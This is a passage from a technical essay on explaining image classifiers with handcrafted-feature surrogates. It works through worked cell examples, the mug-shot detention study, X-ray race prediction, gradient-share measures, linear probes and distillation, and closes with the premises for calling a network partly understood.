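| Features nobody measured | Subtract the other three from 3 | 0.9 |

The last figure is the least certain because it includes the errors in the other three. The sources can also interact. For instance, noisy measurements blur a curved relationship, so better measurements may make the flexible learner more useful. A direct test is to propose a feature, measure it and see whether the shared residual shrinks. A good place to look for such a feature is in pairs of cells whose measured features match but whose scores differ greatly in both networks.

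### Whether the residual helps with the task

A residual can be consistent from one network to the next and still be useless for classification. To find out whether it carries information about the true label y, the laboratory regresses the label on the surrogate and the classifier together, using images that neither has seen:

y = α + βg + γf + error.

Since f = g + r, the coefficient γ measures what the residual adds once the surrogate's prediction is known. If g is the least-squares fit on the same images, r is uncorrelated with g and

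γ = Cov(y, r)/Var(r).

In the cell example, the features capture the whole difference between round and elongated cells, and the residual varies only within each class. Its covariance with the label is zero, so γ is zero. Both networks may respond to dark rims, but rims are equally common in the two classes, so they don't help separate them. In Eshbaugh's insurance network, by contrast, the entire advantage over a linear model lay in the residual.

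A positive γ may mean that the network uses an unmeasured feature, measures a familiar one more accurately than the mask does, or combines familiar features better than the surrogate does. A fairer test puts the features themselves into the regression instead of g. Their coefficients can then adjust to the label, so the test measures only what the classifier adds beyond any weighted sum of the features.

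### Subgroups and tails

Residual variance is an average over images, so it doesn't show where a surrogate fails. A residual variance of 3 could be 3 for every kind of cell, or 2 for 90% of cells and 12 for the other 10%, since 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3.

Predictions from the features can also be consistently too high or too low for a whole subgroup. Suppose one cell in twenty comes from a second microscope, and the network scores those cells 4 units higher than other cells with the same features. The shift adds only 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 0.76 to the residual variance, about 6 per cent of the variance in the score, so R² barely changes. But a round cell that would normally score −3 now scores 1, and the network calls it elongated. The average residual for each microscope, clinic and patient group would reveal the shift.

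The largest residuals are worth inspecting one image at a time. Some will be merged cells or failed masks, and others may share a visible property that nobody measured. Decisions often depend on extreme scores, and the surrogate for top-quark jets did much worse at a strict threshold than its AUC suggested. Rare failures are harder to study because a test set of 300 cells may contain none.

Sorting images by the classifier's score can make a good surrogate look faulty. Because f contains r, images with high scores tend to have positive residuals even when the surrogate is as good as it can be. In the cell example, the regression of r on f has a slope of 3/13, so a cell with a score of 8 has an expected residual of about 1.8. The laboratory can avoid this problem by grouping cells by the surrogate's prediction. A well-fitted surrogate has an average residual of zero at every level of its prediction,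 so a nonzero average at any level shows a real fault.

### A network that predicts judges' decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied the unexplained part of an image network's output in unusual detail. They trained a convolutional network to predict, from a mug shot alone, whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. The mug shots came from arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, between 2017 and early 2020. The researchers trained the network on 22,696 cases and tested it on 9,604 others, with no person in both sets.

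Judges detained 23.3 per cent of the defendants in the test set. The network's AUC was 0.625, and a model that also used the charge, prior record, age and sex reached 0.780.

The true label here is the judge's decision, and Ludwig and Mullainathan reject the idea that a face predicts how a defendant will behave. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) argued in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that apparent successes in recognising criminals from their faces result from inadequate experimental design. A claim about judges is more plausible, since judges see the defendants and may react to them.

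The researchers then regressed the network's predicted probability of detention on facial features that earlier work had linked to human decisions. Age, sex and race came from official records. Paid participants rated skin tone and how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each face looked. To capture anything else that people might notice, other participants guessed which defendant in each pair of mug shots the judge had detained. The table adds these features one group at a time, followed by two new ones that the researchers found later.

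| Features in the regression | Adjusted R² for the network's prediction |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.195 |
| + age and race | 0.199 |
| + skin tone | 0.204 |
| + four rated impressions | 0.220 |
| + human guess | 0.223 |
| + "well-groomed" | 0.236 |
| + "heavy-faced" | 0.273 |

The network's predictions were 11.9 percentage points higher for men than for women, and that gap accounts for nearly nine tenths of the variance that all the known features explain. Among defendants of the same sex, the other known features explain only about 3 per cent of the variance [(0.223 − 0.195)/(1 − 0.195)]. As with the within-class R² for cells, the known features explain much less once one large group difference is removed.

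The regression's linear form doesn't seem to be the main cause of the shortfall, since Ludwig and Mullainathan report qualitatively similar results with less restrictive formulas. A forest of decision trees fitted to all the features would be a stronger test because it could also find combinations of features.

### Signal and noise in the mug-shot residual

More than three quarters of the variance in the network's predictions was still unexplained. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that this could be prediction error, so they tested for task signal by regressing the judges' decisions on the known features and the network's prediction.

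The network alone had an adjusted R² of 0.0331 for the decisions, compared with 0.0162 for the demographic features and rated impressions. Both figures are small because a judge's yes-or-no decision is hard to predict from a photograph. The network and the features together reached 0.0370, so the network adds 0.0208 to the features, while the features add only 0.0039 to the network. The remaining 0.0123 is shared by both. By this measure, about 63 per cent of the network's predictive power (0.0208 of 0.0331) comes from the part of its output that the known features don't explain.

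The coefficient on the network's prediction fell slightly, from 0.696 when the prediction was used by itself to 0.617 after the researchers added all the known features and the human guess. If two defendants match on those features but the network's predictions for them differ by 10 percentage points, their actual detention rates differ by about 6 points. The residual therefore contains something related to judges' decisions.

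It probably also contains a good deal of noise. The coefficient of 0.617 applies to the residual, because the regression holds the known features fixed. For the overall coefficient to be 0.696, the part of the prediction that the known features explain must have a coefficient of about 0.97, since

0.223 × 0.97 + 0.777 × 0.617 ≈ 0.696.

A 10-point difference in the network's prediction goes with a difference of nearly 10 points in the detention rate when it comes from the known features, but only 6 points when it comes from the residual. If random error in the predictions causes the shortfall, noise makes up about 38 per cent of the residual's variance (30 to 47 per cent allowing for the standard error). The network's predictions may instead be too extreme in general for faces that differ in unfamiliar ways. Training a second network and correlating the two sets of residuals would show how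 much of the noise is specific to one run.

The network and human experts seem to use different information. Fifteen staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society made 360 guesses about which defendants a judge had detained. Their guesses predicted the judge's decisions with an adjusted R² of 0.0165, and the network's predictions had an adjusted R² of 0.0166 on the same cases. Combining the two gave 0.0338, slightly more than the sum. The estimate is rough because there were only 360 guesses.

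### Turning the residual into words

Comparing real photographs with high and low predictions doesn't reveal much about which features the network uses, because any two faces differ in many ways unrelated to the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore generated pairs of artificial faces that differ mainly in what the network responds to.

The researchers used a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real mug shots. This competition pushes the first network to produce realistic faces. Starting from a random artificial face, the researchers moved in small steps in the direction that most changed the detention network's prediction, while staying among the faces the generator could produce. In one example, the predicted risk ranged from 13 to 41 per cent. Without the generator, the same procedure altered the pixels until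 the image no longer looked like a face.

The method was first tested on age, where the answer was already known. Participants picked the older face in 97.8 per cent of the morphed pairs, and 81.5 per cent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

Fifty-four participants each looked at 50 pairs of morphed faces and guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk of detention. They learned the right answer after each guess and earned money for correct guesses. At first they did little better than chance, but after 30 pairs their accuracy was 67 per cent. People who guessed from real mug shots were right only 51.4 per cent of the time. The 54 participants then described the difference between the morphed faces in their own words, and three research assistants who didn't know the study's findings sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40 per cent of the participants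 named something related to grooming.

Outsiders named the difference between the morphed faces because a researcher might see whatever theory she already had in mind. Agreement among strangers is better evidence that the difference is in the images. It doesn't show that the feature matters in real photographs, so a separate group of 343 people rated the mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, without using the network's predictions. These ratings alone explained 2.5 per cent of the variance in the predictions, and better-groomed defendants had lower predicted risk.

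To find a second feature, the researchers had to hold grooming constant. They paired each detained defendant with a released one who matched on grooming and skin tone, then trained a new detention network on these pairs. Grooming can't help separate the two groups in this data, so morphs based on the new network should bring out other differences. Holding grooming constant directly would have required human ratings at each of the hundreds of steps in a morph, and predicting those ratings with another network would have introduced errors that build up from step to step.

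Another 52 participants described the new morphs, and about 22 per cent of their comments mentioned a wide, round or heavy face. Independent ratings of "heavy-faced" explained 3.8 per cent of the variance in the original network's predictions, and the network predicted lower risk for heavier faces.

### What the two new features explain

Adding both features raised the total explained from 22.3 to 27.3 per cent. This 5-point gain is larger than that from all the known features other than sex, but it is only about 6 per cent of what was previously unexplained. Ludwig and Mullainathan say the procedure could continue, although it is unclear how many rounds are possible before matching defendants on every earlier feature becomes too difficult.

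Grooming explains 2.5 per cent of the variance on its own but adds only 1.3 points to the known features, because it overlaps with them. Once it enters the regression, the coefficient for attractiveness falls to about zero, which suggests that the network's apparent bias toward attractive faces was largely a response to grooming or something close to it. Being heavy-faced overlaps much less with the known features and adds 3.7 points even when it enters last.

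Measurement error probably hides part of the effect of grooming. Two people's ratings of the same photograph had a correlation of only 0.14. Each test photograph had an average of 10.8 ratings, and the mean of k ratings with correlation c has a reliability of

kc/(1 + (k − 1)c),

which comes to 0.64 here. Perfectly reliable ratings would therefore explain about 0.025/0.64, or 3.9 per cent of the variance, roughly as much as the ratings for heavy-faced explain now. Remeasuring is easier for this feature than for most, because it only takes more raters.

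The two features also predict what judges did. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the heaviest- and lightest-faced quarters. When the network's prediction was included in the same regression, grooming added no significant predictive power, but heavy-facedness did. The network had apparently missed some of the information in the human ratings of heavy-facedness.

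Participants described the grooming difference with words such as "shaved", "moustache" and "scruffy", which suggests that grooming may explain more of the predictions for men than for women. The main regressions, however, give grooming a single coefficient for both sexes. The procedure is better suited to common features than to rare ones. If a facial bandage greatly raised the predicted risk for one defendant in a hundred, it would seldom appear in a bank of 100 morphed pairs, and few participants would mention it.

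### Limits of the mug-shot study

Both new features are attributes, so the study shows how people can name part of a residual, but it does not provide a measurement computable from pixels. People can name only what the morphs show, and the morphs cannot show a kind of face that the generator is unable to produce. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises a related problem for medical images, where a generated image may reflect the generator's tendencies or the search procedure as much as the classifier. Ludwig and Mullainathan's best protection against this problem is their use of independent ratings of real mug shots.

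The classifier was weak, so noise makes up more of its output than it would for a network that sorts cells with few errors. The percentages may therefore be a poor guide to accurate classifiers. They also come from one county. The researchers set aside 19,009 cases, including the last six months of arrests, and analysed them only after the journal had accepted the article. The main findings were qualitatively similar in these cases, so repeated testing on the same 9,604 cases is unlikely to have produced them.

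No replication in another court system seems to have appeared by mid-2026. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists the papers that cite *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, and none of their titles mentions one. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, treats the study and several related approaches as a proof of concept, which seems fair. In follow-up work, Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2025) use generated counterfactual images to measure visual polarization, and Carlson (2025) frames discovery in unstructured data as a problem of testing many hypotheses at once.

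Ludwig and Mullainathan ran an experiment in which participants played the judge and saw artificial mug shots that they had randomly made more or less groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to detain the less groomed and the thinner-faced defendants. The result is only suggestive about real judges, because the participants were ordinary people making hypothetical decisions. Ludwig and Mullainathan don't claim to have shown that grooming or facial width causes judges to detain people. The experiment also didn't test whether the network's prediction would change if only the grooming in a photograph changed.

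## Whether the classifier uses the features that predict it

As the cell example showed, a surrogate can predict a classifier's score from a feature that has no effect on that score. Suppose a second laboratory uses a stain that makes elongated cells brighter than round ones. In its photographs, the aspect ratio a runs from 1 to 2, and the mean brightness m always equals 60 + 40a. Its classifier computes the score f = 8a − 12, so it responds only to shape. A surrogate that uses only brightness, g = (m − 120)/5, reproduces every score exactly, so its R² is 1.

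Suppose another network actually computes (m − 120)/5. It gives every photograph the same score as the shape network does. Any statistic calculated from these photographs and scores, including R², within-class R² and ADO, is therefore the same for both networks, even though one ignores brightness and the other uses only brightness. Adding more photographs with the same stain would not distinguish the two networks.

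Two real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so a regression on both will tend to favour the one the network uses. But this works only if the laboratory has measured that feature well. If the network responds to an unmeasured dark rim that is more common in dim cells, brightness will predict the score even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether the network relies on a feature, the laboratory can edit the feature, select images in which it is no longer correlated with the class, or compute how the score responds to tiny changes in the pixels.

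### Editing one feature

If the laboratory brightens a round cell from 100 to 140 without changing its outline, the shape network's score stays at −4 and the brightness network's score rises from −4 to 4. The laboratory can therefore tell the two networks apart with one edited image, which it could not do with any number of ordinary photographs.

Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Morpho-MNIST*, provide formulas and edits for the shapes of handwritten digits. To measure stroke thickness, their software enlarges the digit, finds the line running along the middle of each stroke, and doubles the average distance from that line to the edge. Slant is

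α = arctan(−S₁₂/S₂₂),

where S₂₂ is the digit's vertical spread and S₁₂ records how horizontal and vertical position vary together. The edits thin a digit's strokes by about 70 per cent, double their thickness, swell one spot, or cut small gaps. None of them changes slant, although a horizontal shear would.

Castro and colleagues trained four classifiers on ordinary digits and tested them on a set in which two thirds of the digits had swellings or gaps. On the altered digits alone, accuracy fell by about 5.4 points for a convolutional network, 7.2 for a simpler network and 1.5 for a method that compares each digit with its nearest neighbours. All the classifiers depend on something these edits change, but the test doesn't identify what, because a swelling alters thickness, area and outline together.

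It is hard to change one feature while holding the others fixed. Thickening a stroke adds area and may close a loop. Shearing an upright stroke by 20 degrees makes it 6 per cent thinner. Some changes are impossible, such as doubling a cell's area while keeping both its length and its width. Anyone who claims that a classifier relies on a feature therefore has to state which other features stayed the same.

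Edits can also produce images unlike any in the network's training data, and the score may then change because the image is unusual. The network's uncertainty may not reliably identify such images. When Castro and colleagues trained a network only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels, its uncertainty rose for thicker digits, but without a jump at 3 pixels. Uncertainty distinguished digits outside the training range from those within it with an AUC of only 0.67. The reconstruction error of a network trained to compress and rebuild the digits had an AUC of 0.85.

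*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formal version of this difficulty for correlated inputs. Its index of importance redraws one input at random, keeps the others, and averages half the squared change in the output. Suppose half the second laboratory's cells are round with a brightness of 100 and half are elongated with a brightness of 140. If the new brightness is drawn at random from all cells, half the draws change the brightness network's score by 8, so its index for brightness is ½ × ½ × 64 = 16. The shape network's index for brightness is 0. If the new brightness is drawn only from cells of the same shape, it never changes, and the index is 0 for both networks. Only the draws from all cells distinguish the two networks, and they require bright round cells, which don't occur in the laboratory's photographs.

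### Edits that keep the image realistic

*Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) tries to change a feature while keeping the image realistic. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. It then adjusts the numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most changes the feature, until the feature equals its dataset average. The mug-shot morphs instead followed the direction that most changed the classifier's prediction.

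Giving every test image the same value of the feature prevents the classifier from using it to tell the classes apart. If accuracy then falls a lot, this suggests that the classifier had been using the feature.

| Images | Accuracy on rebuilt images | Accuracy after fixing a feature | Accuracy after fixing a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipses, two classes | 0.854 | aspect ratio 0.494; size 0.812 | 0.786 |
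| Hippocampus scans, two classes | 0.816 | volume 0.530; aspect ratio 0.798; brightness 0.806 | 0.816 |
| Cell nuclei, six classes | 0.581 | size 0.449; saturation 0.468; hue 0.482; aspect ratio 0.519 | 0.524 |

The ellipses test the method. Their classes differ only in aspect ratio, so fixing it should reduce accuracy to chance, and it does. The hippocampus classifier separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. It appears to depend heavily on the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks in the disease, and hardly at all on the other two features. The random features, which are weighted sums of the pixels with random weights, show how much the editing alone lowers accuracy. For ellipses it lowers accuracy considerably, and fixing the vertical position lowered it even further, to 0.750, although position has nothing to do with the classes. A small fall in accuracy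 is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on a feature.

The realism of the edits made a large difference for the brain scans. When the researchers changed volume by adjusting pixels directly, without the autoencoder, accuracy fell only to 0.772. That result alone would have suggested that the classifier depended much less on volume.

But realistic edits may change more than the chosen feature. The second laboratory's photographs contain no bright round cells, so an autoencoder trained on them will probably lengthen a cell when it brightens it. The shape network will then appear to depend on brightness. The method doesn't guarantee that other characteristics stay the same when features are correlated, although the paper says that staying within realistic images preserves them. The brain-scan result shows that the classifier depends on volume or on something that changes with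 it in these scans.

### Matching and reweighting

Matching uses real images only. Suppose the stain is less consistent, so that each class contains some cells of every brightness.

| | Dim | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round cells | 350 | 120 | 30 |
| Elongated cells | 30 | 120 | 350 |

The laboratory can keep 30 dim, 120 medium and 30 bright cells from each class, so that the classes no longer differ in brightness. If brightness is nearly constant within each of these brightness groups, a network that uses only brightness will do little better than chance on the matched cells. A network that separates the 180 matched cells per class as well as it separated the original 500 does not need brightness for the task.

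Reweighting keeps every cell but counts the rare ones more heavily. To give both classes the brightness distribution of the combined sample, each bright round cell must count 6.3 times. The 500 round cells then provide about as much statistical information as 175 equally weighted ones. Matching and reweighting both require the two classes to overlap in brightness. Neither works with the original stain, because every elongated cell is brighter than every round one.

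A network that passes this test may still respond to brightness, since it may use brightness and shape together. To check, the laboratory would compare cells that have the same shape but differ in brightness. Any difference in score could still come from an unmeasured feature, such as the rim.

### Race prediction from X-rays

Networks can identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists cannot. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee et al., 2022) tested possible explanations for this. The preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021), reports AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 for identifying Black patients from chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 when the images came from a different hospital system.

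Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the networks still reached 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of patients with similar body mass index. Breast density predicted race with an AUC of 0.54, or 0.61 with age added, compared with 0.81 for a network that used the mammograms. In the preprint, diagnosed diseases gave AUCs of 0.61 and 0.57 on two sets of chest X-rays. Removing bone-density information from the X-rays left the networks with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94.

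Although these tests predict the true label, not the network's score, they still limit what could explain that score. If the score depended only on body mass index, its AUC could not exceed the highest achievable from body mass index alone. Ordinary images can therefore show that a feature is not enough to explain a classifier, but not that the classifier relies on it. The regression on body mass index assumed a steady trend and could have missed a more complicated pattern, but that is unlikely to account for a gap between 0.55 and 0.97.

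Most of the candidates were tested one or two at a time, so a combination might do better, but it would have to be large. If features are independent and normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, about 45 features with an AUC of 0.61 each are needed to reach a combined AUC of 0.97.

The answer can differ for other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well to another institution. The experiments suggested that the networks predicted race through known confounders, characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

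### Gradients and the tumour study

The gradient of the score, ∇f, is a list of how quickly the score changes as each pixel gets brighter. A handcrafted feature computed from the pixels has a gradient too. If the two gradients point in the same direction, the small change to the image that most affects the feature also most affects the score.

Jin and colleagues compared gradients in their network for head and neck cancer. They had CT scans of 298 patients, 40 of whom had tumours that had spread. They used the slice of each scan where the tumour was largest and set everything outside the tumour to zero. They trained the network on 209 patients and tested it on the other 89. The features were overall brightness, tumour extent (the sum of the two eigenvalues of the intensity-weighted covariance matrix) and the logarithm of the aspect ratio.

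For a single feature, the measure is the squared cosine of the angle between its gradient and ∇f. For several features, it projects ∇f onto the space that their gradients span. Writing ∇f∥ for this projection, the gradient share is

S(x) = ‖∇f∥(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖².

A share of 1 means that a tiny change to the image can't alter the score without altering at least one feature. A share of 0 means that the tiny change with the greatest effect on the score doesn't alter any of the features.

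Jin and colleagues trained a second network with an alignment term that rewarded a high gradient share for each of the three features. The table gives averages over the test images.

| Feature | Plain network | Network trained with the alignment term |
|---|---|---|
| Overall brightness | 0.08% | 0.34% |
| Tumour extent | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Log aspect ratio | 1.3% | 0.95% |
| All three jointly | 12% | 16% |
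| Three random features jointly | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

The 16 per cent emphasised in the paper is for the network trained to align with the features, and the plain network's figure is 12 per cent. A variant of the measure follows the gradient from each image to the decision boundary and combines the shares along the way. It gives 14 per cent for the plain network and 19 per cent for the aligned one.

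The joint share is much larger than the sum of the single shares, which is 5.2 per cent for the plain network and 3.7 for the aligned one. This can happen when the features' gradients point in similar directions. For example, if two gradients are 20 degrees apart and ∇f lies in their plane at right angles to one of them, the single shares are 0 and 12 per cent, but the joint share is 100 per cent. Much of the joint share of 12 or 16 per cent therefore belongs to combinations of the three features and can't be divided among them.

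It is unclear how much the alignment term achieved. It rewarded the sum of the single shares, but on the test images that sum fell, and only the share for brightness rose. The joint share rose with a p-value below 10⁻⁶, but that reflects variation between test images, not between training runs. Only one network of each kind was trained, so a different random start might explain the difference. The balanced accuracies, 0.681 for the plain network and 0.688 for the aligned one, are too imprecise to show whether alignment helped or hurt accuracy, because the test set had only about 12 patients whose tumours had spread. Correcting the prediction for one of them would raise balanced accuracy by about 4 points.

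### A weak baseline and unrealistic pixels

The shares are large compared with those of random features, as Jin and colleagues argue, but random features are a weak baseline. The images have 512 × 512 = 262,144 pixels, and a random direction in that many dimensions has an expected share of 1/262,144, or 0.0004 per cent. Three random directions together have an expected share of 0.0011 per cent, almost exactly the measured baseline, so the baseline reflects little more than the number of pixels. A network that averages neighbouring pixels tends to have a smooth gradient, as do the three features. The network's gradient would therefore probably overlap with theirs more than with random noise, even if the network did not use the features. A fairer baseline would be an equally smooth feature with no connection to cancer, such as the tumour's horizontal position in the image.

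The formula for tumour extent raises another problem. Its derivative at pixel u is

(‖u − μ‖² − extent) / overall brightness,

where μ is the tumour's centre. This is largest in the corners of the image, where every real input is black. The gradient of tumour extent therefore mostly describes the effect of adding faint light far from the tumour. Gradients involve only tiny edits, but these edits can be just as unrealistic as large ones. When the 2024 study adjusted hippocampal volume by following the feature's gradient in the pixels, it ran into the same difficulty. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* also notes that the size of a gradient share is hard to connect to a feature's importance.

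### Gradient share and variance explained

R² depends on how much each property varies from image to image, whereas the gradient share gives equal weight to all directions of change, including those in which real images never differ. A joint gradient share of 12 per cent therefore does not mean that the three features explain 12 per cent of the variance in the network's score. Suppose f = u + v, where u and v are independent sums over separate sets of pixels and have gradients of equal length. If u has a variance of 99 across the images and v a variance of 1, u explains 99 per cent of the variance in f but has a gradient share of 50 per cent.

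The two measures differ even more when features are correlated. In the second laboratory, brightness has an R² of 1 for the shape network because it is correlated with aspect ratio. A gradient does not depend on which features occur together. It measures only how the score would respond to a small change, not a large one.

Explaining the probability instead of the score can change R², but it doesn't change the gradient share of a single image, because converting the score to a probability multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), which changes its length but not its direction. Neither measure can be calculated from the other, so finding R² for the tumour network would require regressing its scores on the three measured features.

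### What a retinal network retains

A network can also carry information about a feature in its internal layers without using it for its output. Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, with 140,000 retinal photographs from 68,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained a separate network to predict each of 93 variables, including age, sex, blood pressure and whether the photograph showed the left or right eye. They then used linear regression to predict every variable from each of 19 internal layers of every network, which took about 164,000 regressions.

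Suppose blood pressure is easy to predict from the internal layers of a network trained to predict age. The network may have learned something about the retina that is useful for both, such as the shape of the vessels, or blood pressure may just rise with age. To tell these apart, Blumer and colleagues also predicted blood pressure from people's actual ages and, in a separate regression, from the network's final estimate of age. The correlation between age and blood pressure is a sufficient explanation if these regressions do about as well as the one using the internal layers. If the layers do much better, they contain information about blood pressure beyond what age provides.

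The layers did much better for most pairs of variables, but all three gave comparable results for systolic blood pressure and age. The regression on the network's final estimate is closely related to a surrogate. With a single continuous feature, R² is the same whichever variable predicts the other, so this regression also shows how much of the network's output the feature could explain. A feature can therefore have a low R² for the output and still be easy to predict from the layers.

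Being able to predict a variable from a network's layers is poor evidence that the network uses it. Age and which eye was photographed were easy to predict whatever the network was trained on. Variables a network wasn't trained on were usually easiest to predict from its middle layers and harder from later ones, so some of this information faded before it reached the output. Height was easier to predict from networks trained on sex or testosterone than from the one trained on height itself, although its R² never exceeded 0.3. The grid also includes a network trained on random numbers, which provides a baseline for the information any such network would retain.

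The same caution applies to the X-ray study. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race. It did so with an AUC of 0.86, so the disease network had kept information about race. The experiment does not show that this network's diagnoses depended on race, though the authors reasonably warn that a network might use such information to misdiagnose Black patients.

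### Equal use, unequal variance

Even when a network uses a feature, the feature's share of the variance in an internal layer is a poor measure of how much it matters. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several independent features, each through its own output. Because every feature had the same role, the researchers could compare how much internal variance each one accounted for.

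In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs. It was trained to output the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. It learned to do both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the outputs. A plot of that layer's two main directions of variation showed two clusters defined entirely by the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features present in only 10 per cent of the examples also accounted for less variance than common ones.

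Lampinen and colleagues checked that the variance they measured affected the outputs. They took the difference between a layer's average activity with and without a feature, then added it to or subtracted it from the layer's activity for each example. This could reverse the network's answer for either feature without affecting the other. The hard feature, which had less variance, needed a much smaller change.

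They also used artificial images of objects with different colours, textures and shapes. Colour accounted for the most variance in convolutional networks without shortcut connections between layers, whereas shape did in ResNets, which have them. Both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When the images contained three objects and some questions concerned relations between them, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both kinds. How much variance a feature accounts for therefore depends on the network's design and the task as well as the feature itself.

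These results are another reason not to treat a feature's share of AlexNet's internal variance as a measure of its importance. R² for the score avoids this problem because it is calculated on the output itself.

### Students and teachers

Distillation raises the same question, because a student model may reproduce its teacher's answers while relying on different parts of the image. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Hashemi et al., 2026) compares teachers and students using heatmaps that divide a classifier's output among the pixels. It sums these relevance values within patches of 8 × 8 pixels and correlates the student's sums with the teacher's.

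The main comparison used a ResNet18 teacher and a narrower student that classified wading birds. Students trained only on the teacher's outputs matched its heatmaps less well than students trained with the paper's method, SubDistill, which also trains the student to imitate selected parts of the teacher's internal layers. In some example images, only the SubDistill student's heatmap was concentrated on the bird's head and beak, as the teacher's was. The gap widened when the students had 25 per cent of the training data rather than 80 per cent.

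SubDistill students were also more accurate than output-only students, at 93.6 per cent against 90.8 with the larger training set and 89.7 against 83.5 with the smaller one. Some of the closer match may come from making fewer mistakes. Comparing the students only on images that both classify correctly would help to show how much.

SubDistill chooses the internal directions that most affect the gap between the teacher's scores for its top class and the runner-up. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the directions with the most variance instead could miss important features. But choosing by variance lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points in five of six tests and raised it by 2 points in the other, so variance was a reasonable way to choose directions for these photographs.

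Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a large ResNet into a smaller one and measured how much of each heatmap fell on the object in the photograph. With a small weight on the teacher's outputs, the share of the coarse heatmap on the object was 4 per cent higher than for a student trained without a teacher. The share for a finer heatmap fell in all five training settings, by 8 to 20.5 per cent. They conclude that distillation passes on the regions a model uses more readily than the fine detail.

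Its measure does not test that directly, because it compares heatmaps with the object's outline and not with the teacher's heatmaps. For example, when a large vision transformer, a different type of image network, taught a small one, the student's share for the fine heatmap fell from 0.069 to 0.032, which was also the teacher's share. If these numbers are right, the student became worse at highlighting the object and more like its teacher. The paper also says that convolutional students consistently lost fine detail, but in its table one of them, EfficientNet-B0, gained about a third.

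Two other studies use methods other than heatmap comparison to examine what students learn. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) found that a distilled student used fewer internal features per image than a network of the same design trained without a teacher. This suggests the student learned a different solution from the ordinary network, but not necessarily the teacher's. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on the teacher's errors disproportionately, and more so as the student depends more on the teacher. This suggests copying, but a student can learn to repeat an error from different evidence in the image.

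Another limit of heatmaps is that they show which part of an image a classifier relies on, but not which property of that part. Heatmaps for two classifiers may both highlight a bird's beak even though one classifier responds to its colour and the other to its length. Changing the beak's colour and comparing how the two classifiers' scores change would reveal the difference.

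## What must be shown before a classifier is called partly understood

A few features can predict a classifier's output even if it doesn't use them, and a classifier that does use them may also respond to something nobody has measured. To call its network partly understood, the laboratory therefore has to establish four premises:

1. A few features that a person can name predict the network's output on new images.
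2. They predict it better than the true class of the image would.
3. The network relies on those features.
4. The residual has a known limit or known contents, so the laboratory can say how often the surrogate goes wrong or what it leaves out.

If all four premises hold, the laboratory can predict most of the network's outputs, change an output by changing a feature, and warn users where the predictions fail. That is a reasonable meaning of "partly understood", but some researchers want more. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in interpretability research, contrasts explanations that help people predict and control a network with the search for the one true algorithm it runs. None of the four premises is about an algorithm, so someone who thinks understanding requires finding that algorithm can accept all four and still deny that the network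 is partly understood. Surrogates can support only the more modest claim that people partly understand the network's behaviour.

### What survives when a premise fails

If the features don't predict the classifier's output on new images, the surrogate describes only the images used to fit it. Even if they do, the prediction may hold only for familiar kinds of image and fail on unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in small language models that had learned to match closing brackets to opening ones. They simplified each model by compressing the internal vectors it uses to find the matching bracket to four dimensions. The simplified model agreed with the original nearly 100 per cent of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns it differed considerably from the original,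 which was still almost always right.

A second simplification, which made the model attend to a single earlier position, was slightly more accurate than the original on strings nested more deeply than those in training. A surrogate tested only on familiar inputs can therefore make a network look either less or more capable than it is. These surrogates were altered copies of the original models, not models built from handcrafted features, so the gaps may differ in size for image classifiers. If a surrogate's predictions fail on unfamiliar images, the claim to partly understand the classifier applies only to one population, such as photographs from one clinic.

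If the features predict the network's output no better than the true class does, the result supports only a claim about the task, that the network and the features both separate round cells from elongated ones. ELUDE's result for indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't establish much more than this.

If the network doesn't rely on the features, the surrogate can still predict its scores. In the second laboratory, brightness predicts every score of a network that responds only to shape, as long as the stain stays the same.

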